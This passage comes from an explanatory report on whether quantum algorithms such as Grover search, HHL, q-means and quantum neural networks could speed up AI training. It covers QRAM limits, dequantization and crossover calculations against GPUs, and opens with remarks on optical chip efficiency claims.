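Claimed efficiency can be even higher on small tasks. *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* claims 74,800 trillion operations per joule for ACCEL, a Chinese chip from 2023. That would be 37 times the 2036 threshold if it applied to general AI work. But more than 99% of those operations are light spreading through an optical layer, and the tests used pictures of clothing, short videos and a version of ImageNet with three classes instead of 1,000. TechRadar's *Not exactly a DeepSeek moment for AI accelerators*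 notes that neither ACCEL nor LightGen, a newer optical chip with claimed gains of more than 100-fold, is meant to replace GPUs for training large models or running arbitrary software.

Extrapolation is harder to judge because the scaling argument behind it is sound. *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* estimates about 3 trillion operations per joule for its complete system, similar to a GPU's efficiency, and projects 500 trillion for a version with 32 × 32 lasers. If the projection is right and the whole machine reaches the market in 2036 with 8-bit precision, it would be about 70 times as efficient as a Rubin site is today. GPUs on their present trend would have improved 29-fold by then, so the optical machine would lead by a factor of about 2.5, well short of ten.

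## Which AI calculations quantum algorithms could speed up

Analogue and optical chips would do the same multiplications as a GPU using less energy. A quantum computer would instead solve some problems in far fewer operations, although each operation is much slower. Its value for AI therefore depends on which calculations have a quantum algorithm and how many operations that algorithm saves.

### Why a quantum computer is not a faster general computer

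A quantum computer can run any ordinary program, including a neural network, but doing so takes at least as many operations as on an ordinary computer. It saves operations only on problems whose structure lets the wrong answers cancel out. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers works because factoring comes down to finding the interval at which a sequence of numbers repeats, where amplitudes can reinforce each other. Most problems have no known pattern of this kind.

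A quantum computer can apply a function to 2⁵⁰ inputs in superposition with one sequence of gates, but a measurement then returns only one random input and its result. An ordinary computer could produce the same thing by picking an input at random. A cleverer measurement would not help much, because Holevo's theorem shows that no measurement can retrieve more than *n* ordinary bits from *n* qubits. Popular accounts often say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once, which leaves out this limit on reading the answers.

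Even researchers optimistic about the field accept that this makes applications hard to find. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, a 2026 review from Google's AI and quantum laboratories, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch write that many real-world problems "do not appear sufficiently quantum shaped".

The broadest search for AI problems that suit quantum algorithms is *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, a survey by Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025). They compared how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *N*, on quantum and ordinary computers. If one method takes *N*² steps and another takes *N*, doubling *N* quadruples the steps in the first and doubles them in the second. Such formulas leave out constant factors and usually logarithms. They also count a quantum step and an ordinary step as equal, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate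 that a GPU does about 10¹³ times as many operations as a quantum computer for the same money and time.

### Searching with Grover's algorithm

Grover's algorithm finds an item in a list that has no useful order. An ordinary computer has to check half the list on average. Grover's algorithm needs a quantum circuit that recognises the right item, and it works like this for a list of four:

1. Put the qubits into an equal superposition of all the items. Each item has an amplitude of 0.5, so a measurement would find the right one a quarter of the time.
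2. Run the checking circuit, which flips the sign of the right item's amplitude. The amplitudes are now 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average, which is 0.25. The three wrong items fall to 0 and the right one rises to 1.
4. Measure the qubits, which now give the right item with certainty.

A longer list needs about 0.79√*N* rounds of steps 2 and 3 before the measurement. For a million items, that is 785 rounds, compared with 500,000 ordinary checks. Further rounds would shrink the right item's amplitude again. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can improve on √*N* for a list without structure, so better hardware or programming cannot make the gain exponential.

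Grover's algorithm might be used to choose hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training, such as the number of layers. It would search through combinations of settings, and each check would be a complete training run that the quantum computer would have to carry out itself. A given combination would also have to produce the same result every time, because Grover's algorithm fails when the check gives random errors. Ordinary training doesn't meet this requirement because it involves a lot of randomness.

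The larger problem is that hyperparameter searches are small. The largest one in deep learning that Gundlach and colleagues know of covered several hundred experiments, and they estimate that a search would need about 10²⁴ for a quantum computer to have an advantage. For 400 combinations, Grover's algorithm takes about 16 rounds, so it would speed up the search by at most a factor of 25, even if quantum operations were as fast as a GPU's. A laboratory can also run all 400 training jobs at the same time, whereas Grover's rounds must run one after another.

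Choosing an action in reinforcement learning also involves too few options for Grover's algorithm to save time. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, and Gundlach and colleagues put the break-even point above 10²⁰ options. Searching for the weights of a binary network, where each weight has only two possible values, involves too many combinations even for Grover's algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider this search more promising because there are so many combinations, but a network with 1,000 such weights has about 10³⁰¹ of them, and the algorithm would need about 10¹⁵⁰ rounds, the square root of that number. Ordinary training avoids the search by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

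### Matrix multiplication and attention

Matrix multiplication would be the most valuable target because it makes up nearly all of the arithmetic in a large language model. The usual way of multiplying two dense *N* × *N* matrices takes *N*³ steps. Strassen's method takes about *N*²·⁸ but adds overhead, and the methods with the best theoretical scaling, about *N*²·³⁷, are too cumbersome to use in practice.

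A quantum computer can estimate one entry of a matrix product by storing the relevant row and column as the amplitudes of two small groups of qubits, then using a "swap test" to estimate how much they overlap. Estimating every entry of an *N* × *N* product takes about *N*²/ε steps, where ε is the allowed error, compared with about *N*³ for the standard classical method. The quantum method therefore reduces the number of steps by a factor of *N* × ε. In the widest layers of a large model, *N* is about 16,000. With an error of 1/256, which corresponds to 8-bit precision, the quantum method would need about 64 times fewer steps. This saving is far too small to offset its 10¹³-fold disadvantage per operation.

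The saving is limited because the computer has to output all *N*² entries of the result. Quantum methods save more when less output is needed. If nearly all entries are zero, the work can fall to about *N*⁵ᐟ³ steps, and estimating a single entry can take about √*N* steps. But a neural network needs the whole result, because the next layer uses it as input.

Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others. For *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, it takes about *N*²*d* steps. If only *k* comparisons matter for each token, a quantum computer could find them with a version of Grover's search, in about *N*√(*Nk*) × *d* + *Nkd* steps. With a million tokens and 100 important comparisons for each, that is about 100 times fewer steps. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this gain is much too small to make up for the overhead. Model designers can also skip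 unimportant comparisons on GPUs, by using a quick calculation to predict which ones matter, so the quantum computer's advantage over GPUs is even smaller.

### Clustering the training data

Clustering offers a much larger speedup in theory. Developers group similar documents to remove duplicates and choose useful examples before training. The standard method, *k*-means, assigns each item to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. For *n* items, each described by *d* numbers, one round takes *nkd* steps. The quantum version, *q*-means, takes about *k*²*d* + *k*²·⁵ steps per round, and this number grows only logarithmically with *n*.

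Sorting a billion documents, each described by 1,000 numbers, into 1,000 clusters takes 10¹⁵ steps per round with *k*-means and about 10⁹ with *q*-means, a million times fewer. However, *q*-means requires data that fall into well-separated clusters, and the computer must first load all 10¹² numbers into a quantum memory. With loading included, *q*-means takes about 10,000 times fewer steps than *k*-means over ten rounds.

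A quantum computer would save little on *k*-means clustering, even if it did the calculation instantly, because an ordinary computer needs so little time for it. Ten rounds of *k*-means take about 10¹⁶ multiplications, which a GPU sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish in about a minute. By comparison, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Faster clustering could still help indirectly if it let developers choose better data, but it would not make training itself much faster.

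### Solving linear equations with HHL

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) introduced the best-known exponential speedup for machine learning, an algorithm called HHL. HHL takes a matrix *A* and a list of numbers *b*, and prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution *x* of *Ax* = *b*. Many later proposals for quantum machine learning use it as a component.

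Take two equations, 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ = 1 and 0.25*x*₁ + 0.75*x*₂ = 0. The solution is *x*₁ = 1.5 and *x*₂ = −0.5. Like many matrices, this one has eigenvectors, directions in which it only stretches or shrinks a vector. It leaves (1, 1) unchanged and halves (1, −1), so its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. HHL uses them as follows:

1. **Load *b*.** The computer prepares a state with amplitudes 1 and 0. For *N* equations this takes log₂ *N* qubits, so a billion equations need only 30.
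2. **Find the eigenvalues.** The computer applies gates that imitate a physical system described by *A*. The phase of each eigenvector's part of *b* then rotates at a speed set by its eigenvalue, which the computer records in extra qubits. Here *b* consists of equal parts of (1, 1) and (1, −1).
3. **Divide by them.** The computer rotates one more qubit so that its amplitude for the value 1 is proportional to one over the eigenvalue. It is 0.5 for the (1, 1) part and 1 for the (1, −1) part.
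4. **Undo step 2.** This clears the recorded eigenvalues.
5. **Measure the extra qubit.** If the result is 1, which happens 62.5% of the time here, the other amplitudes are now proportional to the solution. If it is 0, the computer starts again.

The final amplitudes are 0.95 and −0.32, which have the same ratio as the solution's values, 1.5 and −0.5. But the user can't read the amplitudes directly. A measurement gives only the label "1", with 90% probability, or "2", with 10%.

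The original algorithm, HHL, takes about log(*N*) × *s*²κ²/ε steps. *N* is the number of equations, *s* is the number of non-zero entries in each row, ε is the error, and κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Conjugate gradients, a good ordinary method, takes about *Ns*√κ × log(1/ε) steps for a suitable matrix. With a billion equations, ten entries per row and a 1% error, HHL takes about 220 times fewer steps if the condition number is 100, but about 4,500 times more if it is a million.

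Later versions of the algorithm need fewer steps to prepare the quantum state that encodes the solution. In the version from *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015), the number of steps grows roughly with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Measuring a property of that state to within ε still takes at least about 1/ε runs.

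HHL has a real advantage for some problems. Harrow and colleagues showed that solving linear equations in this sense can simulate any quantum computation, so an ordinary computer could match HHL in general only if it could simulate quantum computers efficiently. But the equations in their proof are highly artificial, and the proof does not apply to any particular machine-learning problem.

### HHL's conditions and neural network training

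The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the first prominent warning about using HHL for machine learning in *Read the fine print* (*Nature Physics*, 2015). He listed four conditions for an exponential advantage: the computer must load *b* quickly, *A* must be sparse or have another convenient form, *A*'s condition number must be small, and the user must need only a little information about *x*. If any one of them is not met, the advantage can disappear.

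Ordinary neural network training does not solve a large system of linear equations. Newton's method does, and it could reach a good set of weights in fewer rounds by using the curvature of the error as well as its slope. For a model with 100 billion weights, its matrix would have 10²² entries, so developers don't use it in full. Applying HHL to this system tests all four conditions:

| Condition | What Newton's method would need |
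|---|---|
| Fast loading | *b* is the slope of the error for each of 100 billion weights, and it changes every round |
| Sparse matrix | the effect of changing one weight generally depends on a great many others, so the matrix is dense |
| Small condition number | the error is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so the ratio is usually very large |
| Small output | training needs a new value for every weight |

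HHL can ignore the nearly flat directions, and developers can limit the condition number by altering the equations, but neither helps with loading or output. Gundlach and colleagues report that, with loading and output included, each round takes at least about as many steps as there are weights. That could still be faster than an ordinary Newton's method, but nobody has shown that it would be faster than gradient descent, the method developers use.

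Researchers have also looked for kinds of training that fit HHL better. One proposal is for very wide and deep networks, because training them is close to solving linear equations with one unknown per training example. Researchers checked that the required conditions hold for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. However, the quantum computer outputs only a prediction of the trained network, not its weights, so a company could not train the model on it once and then run the model on GPUs. In another proposal, training time would grow only with the logarithm of the number of weights, but the method requires very sparse weights and small learning steps, among other restrictions.

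A third proposal speeds up the sums inside each neuron without solving linear equations. The number of steps needed to run a network would be proportional to its number of neurons instead of its number of connections. If each neuron has about 16,000 inputs, this could reduce the steps by a factor of about 16,000. But the training time grows as the 1.5th power of the number of examples processed. For 10¹³ examples, this adds a factor of about three million compared with linear growth, so training would take roughly 200 times as many steps as on an ordinary computer.

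Aaronson found one fully worked-out application, calculating how an object scatters radio waves. A formula supplies the matrix and *b*, so the computer has no data to load. The matrix is sparse, its condition number appears to stay small after adjustment, and an engineer needs only a few properties of the solution. Training a large model on text meets almost none of these conditions.

### Loading data with QRAM

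Several of these algorithms assume QRAM, a memory that a quantum computer could read at many addresses in superposition. Without it, loading *N* numbers takes about *N* steps, so even an algorithm that needs only log *N* steps after loading offers little overall speedup.

The leading design is the bucket brigade, which sends a query through a tree of switches. An eight-cell memory has seven switches on three levels and uses a three-qubit address. The first address qubit sets the top switch to left or right. The second passes through it and sets a switch on the next level, and the third sets one on the bottom level. Another qubit then follows the open path to a cell, picks up its content and returns. If the address is in superposition, all eight paths are open at once with different amplitudes. A trillion cells would need only 40 levels, so a query could be fast, but the tree would have about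 a trillion switches.

According to *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021), later work found the design more robust than early critics had thought, because errors in most of the switches do not spread. The critics had argued that the switches would have to be impossibly reliable. The total error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the memory size. HHL could tolerate this error if the switches were good, but a Grover search makes about √*N* queries, so each query needs a correspondingly lower error.

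Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, raise a more fundamental objection about the hardware required. They distinguish active memory, in which outside equipment operates the switches, from passive memory, in which a query travels through on its own. Active memory with error correction needs control electronics for every part of the tree. A memory with a trillion cells would therefore need roughly a trillion small conventional processors, which could solve the original problem themselves.

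Their proof covers a broad family of linear algebra problems that includes matrix inversion. A general quantum algorithm needs at least *k* queries to the memory, where *k* measures how complicated the calculation is. An ordinary computer can do the same calculation with about *k* matrix-vector multiplications. With one processor per memory cell, each multiplication takes about as long as one quantum query, so the quantum advantage disappears. They found an exception for sparse matrices if wires are costly but signals travel instantly, which they consider the least realistic case.

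This argument would not apply to passive QRAM, which nobody controls during a query. But such a device cannot correct its own errors, so every switch would have to be almost perfect. It would also have to exchange data with error-corrected qubits without disturbing them. Jaques and Rattew examined the published designs and found that each fails at least one requirement. They call a version that uses few resources and scales to large sizes "unlikely with existing proposals", though they do not prove that passive QRAM is impossible.

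The amount of data an algorithm must read matters a great deal. Small tables of 2¹⁵ to 2²⁵ bits are useful in quantum chemistry and factoring, where researchers' resource estimates already include everything needed to read them. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the limits on QRAM may restrict some algorithms to problem sizes around 2⁴⁰. A model with 100 billion weights at 4.5 bits each takes up about 2³⁹ bits, while a training set of 10¹³ tokens takes up about 2⁴⁷.

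A quantum computer can also imitate QRAM with an ordinary circuit that goes through the addresses one by one. At 10,000 error-corrected operations a second, roughly the speed Gundlach and colleagues assume, one query to 100 billion weights would take about four months, while a Rubin GPU reads the same weights in three milliseconds.

Problems with a short description do not need the memory. Tomašev and colleagues suggest games as a possible example, because a few rules can generate a very long calculation. Another approach, quantum oracle sketching, processes a stream of data without storing it, but its running time still grows with the amount of data.

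### Reading the answer

Reading out a trained network would take at least as long as loading the data. Suppose a quantum computer has prepared a state whose amplitudes are the 100 billion weights of a model. Each measurement destroys the state and returns the label of one weight. The probability of getting a given label is the square of that weight's amplitude. To learn the size of a typical weight to within 10%, the user has to see its label about 25 times. The computer must therefore prepare the state about 2.5 trillion times, which would take 79 years at 1,000 runs a second. Finding the signs of the weights would take further measurements.

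Quantum algorithms work best when the user asks about the solution as a whole. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of finding what fraction of the unknowns are −1 when each is either 1 or −1. *Quantum algorithms* (2015) adds the example of testing whether two sets of equations have the same solution. A network's prediction can also be a small output, so some proposals return one prediction per run instead of the network's weights. The user then needs the quantum computer for every prediction, with the training data still in its memory.

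### Ewin Tang and dequantization

Some of the exponential advantages would not exist even with QRAM. The first major example was a 2016 quantum algorithm for recommending products. A shop can record its customers' preferences in a matrix with one row per customer and one column per product. Such a matrix usually has low rank, which means a small number of basic tastes explain most of it. The algorithm used this structure to pick a good recommendation in time that grew only as a power of the logarithm of the matrix size, and researchers hoped it was exponentially faster than any ordinary method.

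In 2018 Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that came close to the quantum algorithm's speed. She noticed that the special data structure the quantum algorithm needed would help an ordinary computer too. It stores sums of squares, which let a program pick entries at random in proportion to their squares. For a list containing 3 and 4, the squares are 9 and 16, so the program picks the first entry 36% of the time. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 gives the same odds. By sampling a limited number of rows and columns this way, the program builds a small matrix that approximates the large one well enough to make a recommendation.

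This began dequantization, which means finding an ordinary algorithm that removes most of a quantum algorithm's claimed advantage. Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019) explains that earlier comparisons were misleading because they assumed the quantum computer received its input as a ready-made quantum state, but gave the ordinary computer nothing equivalent. Tang and others have since dequantized algorithms for clustering, finding the main patterns in data, and solving low-rank linear equations.

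Aaronson's 2015 essay already contained a small example. One quantum algorithm classifies an item by comparing it with the average of each of two groups, in about log(*N*)/ε steps, where ε is the allowed error. It can load its data easily only if no small set of numbers is much larger than the rest. When that condition holds, ordinary random sampling takes about log(*N*)/ε² steps. For an error of 1%, the quantum algorithm therefore needs about 100 times fewer steps, which is far from an exponential advantage.

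Dequantization works mainly for low-rank matrices or simple calculations on sparse matrices, so it does not remove HHL's advantage on sparse, high-rank matrices. Jaques and Rattew note that a calculation needing *k* queries on a quantum computer can take about *k*⁹ steps with the leading ordinary method. For *k* = 10, that is 10 queries against about a billion steps. Better ordinary methods may narrow the gap, but the current gap would matter if QRAM needed few resources.

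In *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, Kerenidis (2026), who co-wrote the 2016 recommendation algorithm and works for a quantum company, defends the remaining polynomial advantages. He points out that the dequantized algorithms appear slower in practice than the ordinary programs people already use, so a quantum computer might still beat everything in practical use. This is a fair objection to treating the theory as final, but it does not answer the objection that even these advantages disappear once the control hardware for active memory is counted.

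Measurement error also limits how much a quantum computer can speed up learning from data. A model that has learned from *n* examples typically has an error of about 1/√*n* because its sample is finite. To keep measurement error that small, a quantum computer has to repeat its work at least about √*n* times, so without extra structure in the problem, its running time cannot grow as slowly as the logarithm of *n*.

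### Quantum neural networks

Some researchers are building new kinds of model from quantum circuits instead of trying to speed up existing networks. A variational quantum circuit has gates with adjustable angles, which act as its weights. The quantum computer encodes an input in the qubits, runs the circuit and measures the qubits to get a prediction. A conventional computer then changes the angles to reduce the error. The circuits can be short, and they don't need QRAM because they can process one example at a time.

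Training a quantum neural network requires running many circuits. An ordinary network stores its intermediate results, so working out how to adjust every weight takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network. Measuring a quantum computer's intermediate states destroys them, so the usual method uses two circuits for each angle, one with the angle shifted up and one with it shifted down, and takes the difference between their results. A model with a billion angles would need two billion circuits for one adjustment, each run many times to average out the randomness of measurement.

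The slopes can also shrink to almost zero. In a typical large circuit with random starting angles, changing any one angle barely changes the error, and this change shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Researchers call this a barren plateau. If the variance of the slope halves with each added qubit, then at 50 qubits the typical slope is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and detecting it takes around 10¹⁵ measurements.

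Circuits can be designed to avoid barren plateaus, but the restrictions this requires often make them easy to simulate on an ordinary computer. For example, quantum convolutional networks, which copy a design from image recognition, train well and did well in early tests. Both Kerenidis and Tomašev et al. cite later work showing that an ordinary computer can effectively simulate these networks, given suitable measurements of the data. Kerenidis attributes the early successes to test data that were easy in a way that suited these circuits.

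### The benchmark by Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld

Papers on quantum machine learning had nevertheless often reported better results than ordinary models. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, looked at 55 papers whose titles or summaries contained the word "outperform". About 40% claimed that a quantum model beat an ordinary one, and only three papers found that it did not. The team worked at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers, so it had no commercial reason to look for results unfavourable to quantum models.

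They then tested 12 influential quantum models, chosen by a partly random procedure, in simulations without hardware noise that used up to 18 qubits. The models had to sort data into two classes, using 160 datasets from six kinds of task. They compared these models with standard ones such as small neural networks and support vector machines, an older method that separates classes with a boundary. They tuned the settings of both kinds of model extensively.

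The ordinary models did better overall. When the team removed entanglement, the quantum links between qubits, from several quantum models, the results were often as good or better, although an ordinary computer can easily simulate a circuit without entanglement at any size. Models that combined quantum and ordinary parts performed about as well as the ordinary part alone. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on the task the team considered simplest, in which a flat boundary separates the two classes.

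Selective reporting could explain much of the contrast with earlier papers. The paper gives an example in which 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models and publish the best one against a single ordinary model. If quantum models really score 0.55 on average and ordinary ones 0.65, the published quantum average is 0.74, so quantum models appear better even though nobody has cheated. Poor test data add to the problem. Many papers shrink the MNIST digits to fit a small quantum computer, and at 4 × 4 pixels 70% of the test pictures also appear in the training set.

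The benchmark is strong evidence against the claim that small experiments already show a quantum advantage, but it does not show what a large quantum model could do. Eighteen qubits are few, the datasets were small, and ordinary neural networks also became impressive only at scale. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (Chang and Cerezo, 2025) concludes that the field's capabilities are still unknown after three decades, and that the proven advantages on ordinary data are for contrived tasks.

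Newer work has made some progress on the conflict between training and simulation. Tomašev and colleagues report a generative model from 2025 that a quantum computer can train efficiently but that an ordinary computer is believed unable to sample from. Kerenidis proposes a circuit that gets harder to simulate as a number *k* increases. He estimates that at *k* = 100, simulating one query takes about 10¹⁵ operations, which he considers too slow for commercial use. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, so this is a weak barrier by AI standards, though the simulation might need higher precision. At *k* = 120, a query takes about 10¹⁸ operations, which is a more serious obstacle.

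Kerenidis's circuit is also trainable, but training it could take a very long time. He cuts the number of circuits needed for one adjustment from 4*n*² to 4*kn*, where *n* is the number of qubits. With 300 qubits and *k* = 100, one adjustment still takes 120,000 circuits. His formula for the variance of the slope, *k*³/*n*⁵, gives about 4 × 10⁻⁷ if the constant he leaves open is 1, so each circuit would need roughly a million measurements. One adjustment would then take about 10¹¹ runs, or several months at 10,000 runs a second. He acknowledges that only experiments can show whether such circuits are useful on real tasks.

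Tomašev and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a large enough quantum computer could run an existing neural network exactly, and that developers could then add quantum gates and continue training. The new gates could be set to have no effect, so the enlarged model should be at least as good as the original. This is right about what the model could compute, but it leaves out the computing resources required, because the quantum computer would also have to do all of the original network's arithmetic.

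Some researchers expect the earliest practical benefit to come from using quantum computers to generate training data about molecules and materials for ordinary AI models. Quantum computers also have proven exponential advantages in learning from quantum states that come directly from an experiment. Both uses could make AI better at chemistry and physics, but neither would provide more compute for training language models.

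### Speedups, conditions and relevance

In the table, *N* is the size of the problem (for attention, the number of tokens). The formulas leave out constants and some logarithms.

| AI work | Ordinary steps | Quantum steps | Main conditions | Relevance to large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing hyperparameters or actions (Grover) | *N* | √*N* | the check runs as a quantum circuit and always gives the same result | very low: real searches are far too small |
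| Dense matrix multiplication | *N*³ | *N*²/ε | QRAM, low precision | central to the work, but the saving is only about 64 times at *N* = 16,000 |
| Attention | *N*²*d* | *N*√(*Nk*) × *d* + *Nkd* | QRAM, few important comparisons per token | central to the work, but the saving is only about 100 times at a million tokens |
| Clustering (*q*-means) | *nkd* per round | *k*²*d* + *k*²·⁵ per round | QRAM, well-separated clusters | low: clustering is a tiny share of the total cost |
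| Linear equations (HHL) | *Ns*√κ × log(1/ε) | log(*N*) × *s*²κ²/ε | fast loading, sparse matrix, small condition number, small output | low: ordinary training fails most of the conditions |
| Low-rank recommendation and data analysis | power of log *N*, after dequantization | smaller power of log *N* | QRAM, low rank | low: not the main work of a language model |
| Variational circuits | no general formula | no general formula | slopes large enough to measure, circuit hard to simulate | unknown: no demonstrated advantage on ordinary data |

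## How to calculate when a quantum computer overtakes a GPU

A quantum algorithm can take fewer steps than an ordinary one and still finish later, because each quantum step is slower. Each step also costs more. The number of steps saved usually grows with the size of the problem, so a quantum computer may overtake an ordinary one above a certain size, called the crossover point. In MIT Sloan's *What is a quantum economic advantage?*, the MIT researcher Neil Thompson compares an algorithm to a route, where planning a better one may not be worth the trouble on a short trip.

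Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare a quantum computer with an ordinary computer of the same price, because a buyer could spend the money on either. Suppose the ordinary method takes *f*(*N*) steps for a problem of size *N* and the quantum method takes *g*(*N*). If the quantum computer does *S* times fewer steps in the same time, the crossover is the size at which:

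*f*(*N*) = *S* × *g*(*N*)

*S* is the quantum slowdown. If the ordinary method takes *N*² steps, the quantum method takes *N* steps, and *S* is 1,000,000, the crossover is at *N* = 1,000,000.

The quantum computer must also have enough qubits for the problem. Choi and colleagues consider searching for a short sequence in a long string of DNA, which takes about *N* steps on an ordinary computer and √*N* with Grover's algorithm. If each quantum step takes a million times as long, the quantum computer is faster only for strings of more than 10¹² letters, far longer than a human genome. Numbering that many positions takes 40 logical qubits, or 40,000 physical qubits if each logical qubit needs 1,000. Choi and colleagues expected IBM to have that many in 2026 or 2027, although the growth rate they give elsewhere implies about 2031. Reading the DNA into the machine also takes *N* steps, so the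 method would save time only if the same string were searched many times.

Gundlach and colleagues added a time limit. They allow a month for any one part of the work, since a complete training run should not take more than about a year. The whole method then has five steps:

1. Find out how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, for the best ordinary method and the best quantum one.
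2. Estimate the slowdown for machines of the same price.
3. Solve for the crossover size.
4. Check that a problem of that size fits the available logical qubits.
5. Check how long the quantum computer would take to solve it.

### The slowdown of about 10¹³

Choi and colleagues calculated their million-fold slowdown by comparing one ordinary processor, which runs at 5 billion cycles a second, with IBM's quantum computers, which run about 2 million gates a second. They rounded the ratio up to 10,000 and multiplied it by 100 to account for error correction. This method underestimates the slowdown relative to a GPU, which does thousands of operations at once. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared how many operations each machine can do in one second for one dollar.

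**GPU.** An H100 rented for $2 to $4 an hour in early 2025, so a dollar paid for about 1,200 of them for one second. Each does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, which makes roughly 10¹⁸ in total. (Gundlach and colleagues used Nvidia's figure of 2 × 10¹⁵, which includes the doubling for sparsity, but the rounded result is the same.)

IBM charged $1.60 a second for a quantum processor with 27 physical qubits. If the processor runs 2 million gates a second and error correction cuts that a hundredfold, a dollar buys about 10⁴ logical operations. Gundlach and colleagues raised this estimate to 10⁵ because the machine can work on several qubits at once.

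Dividing 10¹⁸ by 10⁵ gives a slowdown of 10¹³. Choi and colleagues also compared costs and got a slowdown of 10⁸ with error correction included, but they compared the quantum computer with a rented CPU that did 10¹⁴ operations per dollar. The GPU does 10,000 times as many per dollar. The remaining factor of ten comes from a lower estimate of how many gates the quantum computer can run in parallel.

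Counting a quantum gate as equal to an ordinary operation favours the quantum computer in arithmetic, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates.

### What error correction does to speed

The factor of 100 for error correction is a rough allowance. A better estimate starts from the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. Quantum programs use it for ordinary logic. In the surface code, a Toffoli gate takes about 5.5 × *d* rounds of error checks, where *d* is the width of the patch of physical qubits that stores one logical qubit. If the width is 32 and each round takes one microsecond, a gate takes 176 microseconds, so the machine can run about 5,700 per second in sequence. This is close to the 10⁴ per second that Gundlach and colleagues assume.

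The width depends on how often the physical qubits fail. Gundlach and colleagues use this formula for the number of physical qubits per logical qubit:

(4 × log(√10 × *p* / *p*ₗ) / log(*p*ₜ / *p*) + 1)²

Here *p* is the physical error rate, *p*ₗ is the logical error rate the calculation needs, and *p*ₜ is the threshold of about 1%. For a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, physical errors of one in 1,000 require 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. Errors of one in 10,000 require only 900. (The formula assumes a layout that uses about twice as many qubits for a given width as the patch described earlier.)

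With smaller patches, the same hardware holds more logical qubits and each gate takes fewer rounds. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimate that total logical operations per second grow as the 1.5th power of the saving in physical qubits per logical qubit. Making physical errors ten times rarer reduces the physical qubits needed per logical qubit by a factor of 4.4, so the machine does about nine times as many logical operations per second. That would reduce a slowdown of 10¹³ to about 10¹².

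### Grover's algorithm and the limits of a quadratic speedup

With a slowdown of 10¹³, the crossover for searching a list of *x* items is where:

10¹³ × √*x* = *x*

Dividing both sides by √*x* gives √*x* = 10¹³, so *x* is 10²⁶. The quantum computer would need 10¹³ steps. At 10⁵ steps a second, that takes 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years. The GPUs would take just as long to check 10²⁶ items at 10¹⁸ a second, and either option would cost $100 million.

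This far exceeds the one-month limit. In a month the quantum computer could search about 7 × 10²² items, but GPUs of the same price would finish that search in 19 hours. Gundlach and colleagues give lower break-even sizes for choosing hyperparameters (10²⁴) and actions (10²⁰). They presumably allow for better quantum hardware, because these sizes would correspond to slowdowns of only 10¹² and 10¹⁰.

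A quadratic speedup turns *W* ordinary steps into √*W* quantum steps, so its crossover is always at *S*² ordinary steps. A larger speedup changes the result completely:

| Speedup | Quantum steps | Ordinary steps at the crossover | Quantum running time at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | *W*^(1/2) | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years |
| Cubic | *W*^(1/3) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 32 seconds |
| Quartic | *W*^(1/4) | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.2 seconds |

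Babbush and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage* (2021). They found that the overhead of error correction would probably cancel out a quadratic speedup if the ordinary method can run in parallel, according to Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026). Hoefler, Häner and Troyer looked at a wide range of algorithms for fault-tolerant machines in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023). They considered a practical advantage implausible for many of them without better algorithms, and recommended looking for speedups greater than quadratic on problems with little input and output, Wolf and colleagues report.

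Searching with 100 times as many GPUs is 100 times faster. But if 100 quantum computers split a list of *N* items between them, each still needs about √(*N*/100) rounds, so the search is only ten times faster than with one. A company that needs an answer quickly therefore gains much less from buying more quantum computers than from buying more GPUs.

### Matrix multiplication

The quantum method for multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices reduces *N*³ steps to about *N*²/ε, where ε is the allowed error. If *W* is the number of ordinary steps, this is at best *W* to the power of 2/3, so the speedup is less than quadratic. Setting the two methods equal gives:

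10¹³ × *N*² / ε = *N*³, so *N* = 10¹³ / ε

Even without the penalty for precision, the matrices would have to be 10¹³ wide before the quantum computer overtook the GPUs, while the widest layers of today's large models are about 16,000 wide. At that width, the quantum computer would need 10²⁶ steps to compute the full result, which would take 10²¹ seconds, or about 30 trillion years. In a month it could multiply matrices about 500,000 wide, which the GPUs could do in about an eighth of a second.

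To bring the crossover within a month, a dollar would have to buy about 73,000 times as many quantum operations as it does today. The crossover would then be at matrices 140 million wide, still far larger than any model needs. If GPUs follow the 49% trend until 2036, the quantum computer would have to improve about a million-fold by then.

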